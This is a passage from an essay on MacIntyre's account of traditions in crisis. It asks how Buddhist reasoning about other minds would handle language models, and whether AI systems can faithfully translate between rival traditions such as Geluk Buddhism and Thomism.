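An argument of Dharmakīrti's shows how that gap could become serious. In his *Proof of Other Minds*, he infers that other people have minds from their speech and actions, because in his own case an intention comes first. Language models also produce intelligible speech, so a Buddhist logician has to say something about them. There are at least three possible replies:

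- **The model has a mind.** Buddhists would then have to ask whether it can suffer, and whether deleting it is a kind of killing.
- **The speech comes from other minds**, those of the people who wrote the training text, much as an echo comes from someone who shouted. But then speech shows only that some mind was involved somewhere, which doesn't prove that the person in front of you has one.
- **Speech is a sign of mind only in a living body.** This saves the inference about people, but says nothing either way about machines.

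The reply about living bodies is good enough for now, but it wouldn't be if Buddhists had to decide how to treat machines that gave other strong signs of suffering. If trained debaters spent years on the problem, and every sign of mind they proposed either included machines they were sure had no mind or excluded people, the tradition would be in crisis in MacIntyre's sense. They couldn't leave the question open, because Buddhist ethics depends on which beings can suffer.

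In general, the failure has to concern a question that members can't set aside, and it has to persist when competent people use methods they trust. It also can't be due to something else, such as a government that forbids the discussion or a shortage of scholars who know the texts. The responses from 2025 and 2026 show religious scholars extending concepts they already had, and none comes close to meeting these conditions.

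It is too early to be sure, though. Another of MacIntyre's examples comes from physics. Ludwig Boltzmann derived paradoxes from classical mechanics in the nineteenth century, and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom resolved them in the twentieth. Most physicists in between didn't know their science was in crisis. This is another reason for a system to keep a tradition's failed answers, since later members could use them to see whether the same problem had kept returning under different names.

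### Learning a second first language

Members of a tradition in crisis may find help in a rival tradition, but MacIntyre thought they first had to learn it as a "second first language". A child or an immigrant learns a language by living among its speakers until she can say new things in it. She then notices what can't be translated, which someone who relies on a phrasebook may never discover.

Corfield's *More about MacIntyre* (2006) recounts MacIntyre's example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who is at home among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. The Irish call one town Doire Colmcille, after the oak grove of Saint Columba, while the English call it Londonderry, which refers to London's part in the settlement. Each name implies a view about whose town it is, and neither language has a neutral name for it.

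A language model has some advantages as an interpreter between rival traditions. It learned both languages from what people wrote in them, not from a phrasebook, and it can search a rival's entire literature for a discussion of the problem. But it may translate too smoothly. MacIntyre warned that modern international languages make every tradition look translatable because they drop whatever ties the tradition's words to particular beliefs and texts. A chatbot trained to be clear to everyone tends to write in that kind of language. It might explain *ribā* as "interest", for example, although Bilāl committed *ribā* by trading dates for other dates on the spot, with no loan involved.

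Suppose the Buddhist debaters were stuck on the problem of other minds and asked an AI system what a follower of Aquinas would make of it. The Thomist might say that they were looking for an outward sign because they had no concept of a nature, which a thing has whether or not it is using the abilities that go with it. This diagnosis could be helpful, but the Middle Way philosophy that Geluk monks study denies that anything has an intrinsic nature, and a translator could easily render the Thomist's "nature" with the Tibetan word for what they deny. The debaters would then reject the diagnosis before understanding it. A good system would warn them about the word, explain what Thomists use the concept for, and leave them to judge whether the diagnosis accounts for their difficulty.

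Someone also has to check the system's translations. Aquinas could work out what Augustinians and Aristotelians could learn from each other because he had studied both traditions for years, including Aristotle under Albert the Great. Other scholars in Paris knew both well enough to dispute his conclusions. Very few people today have trained in both a Geluk college and a Thomist faculty. Unless more people do, members of both traditions could take a mistranslation for a discovery.
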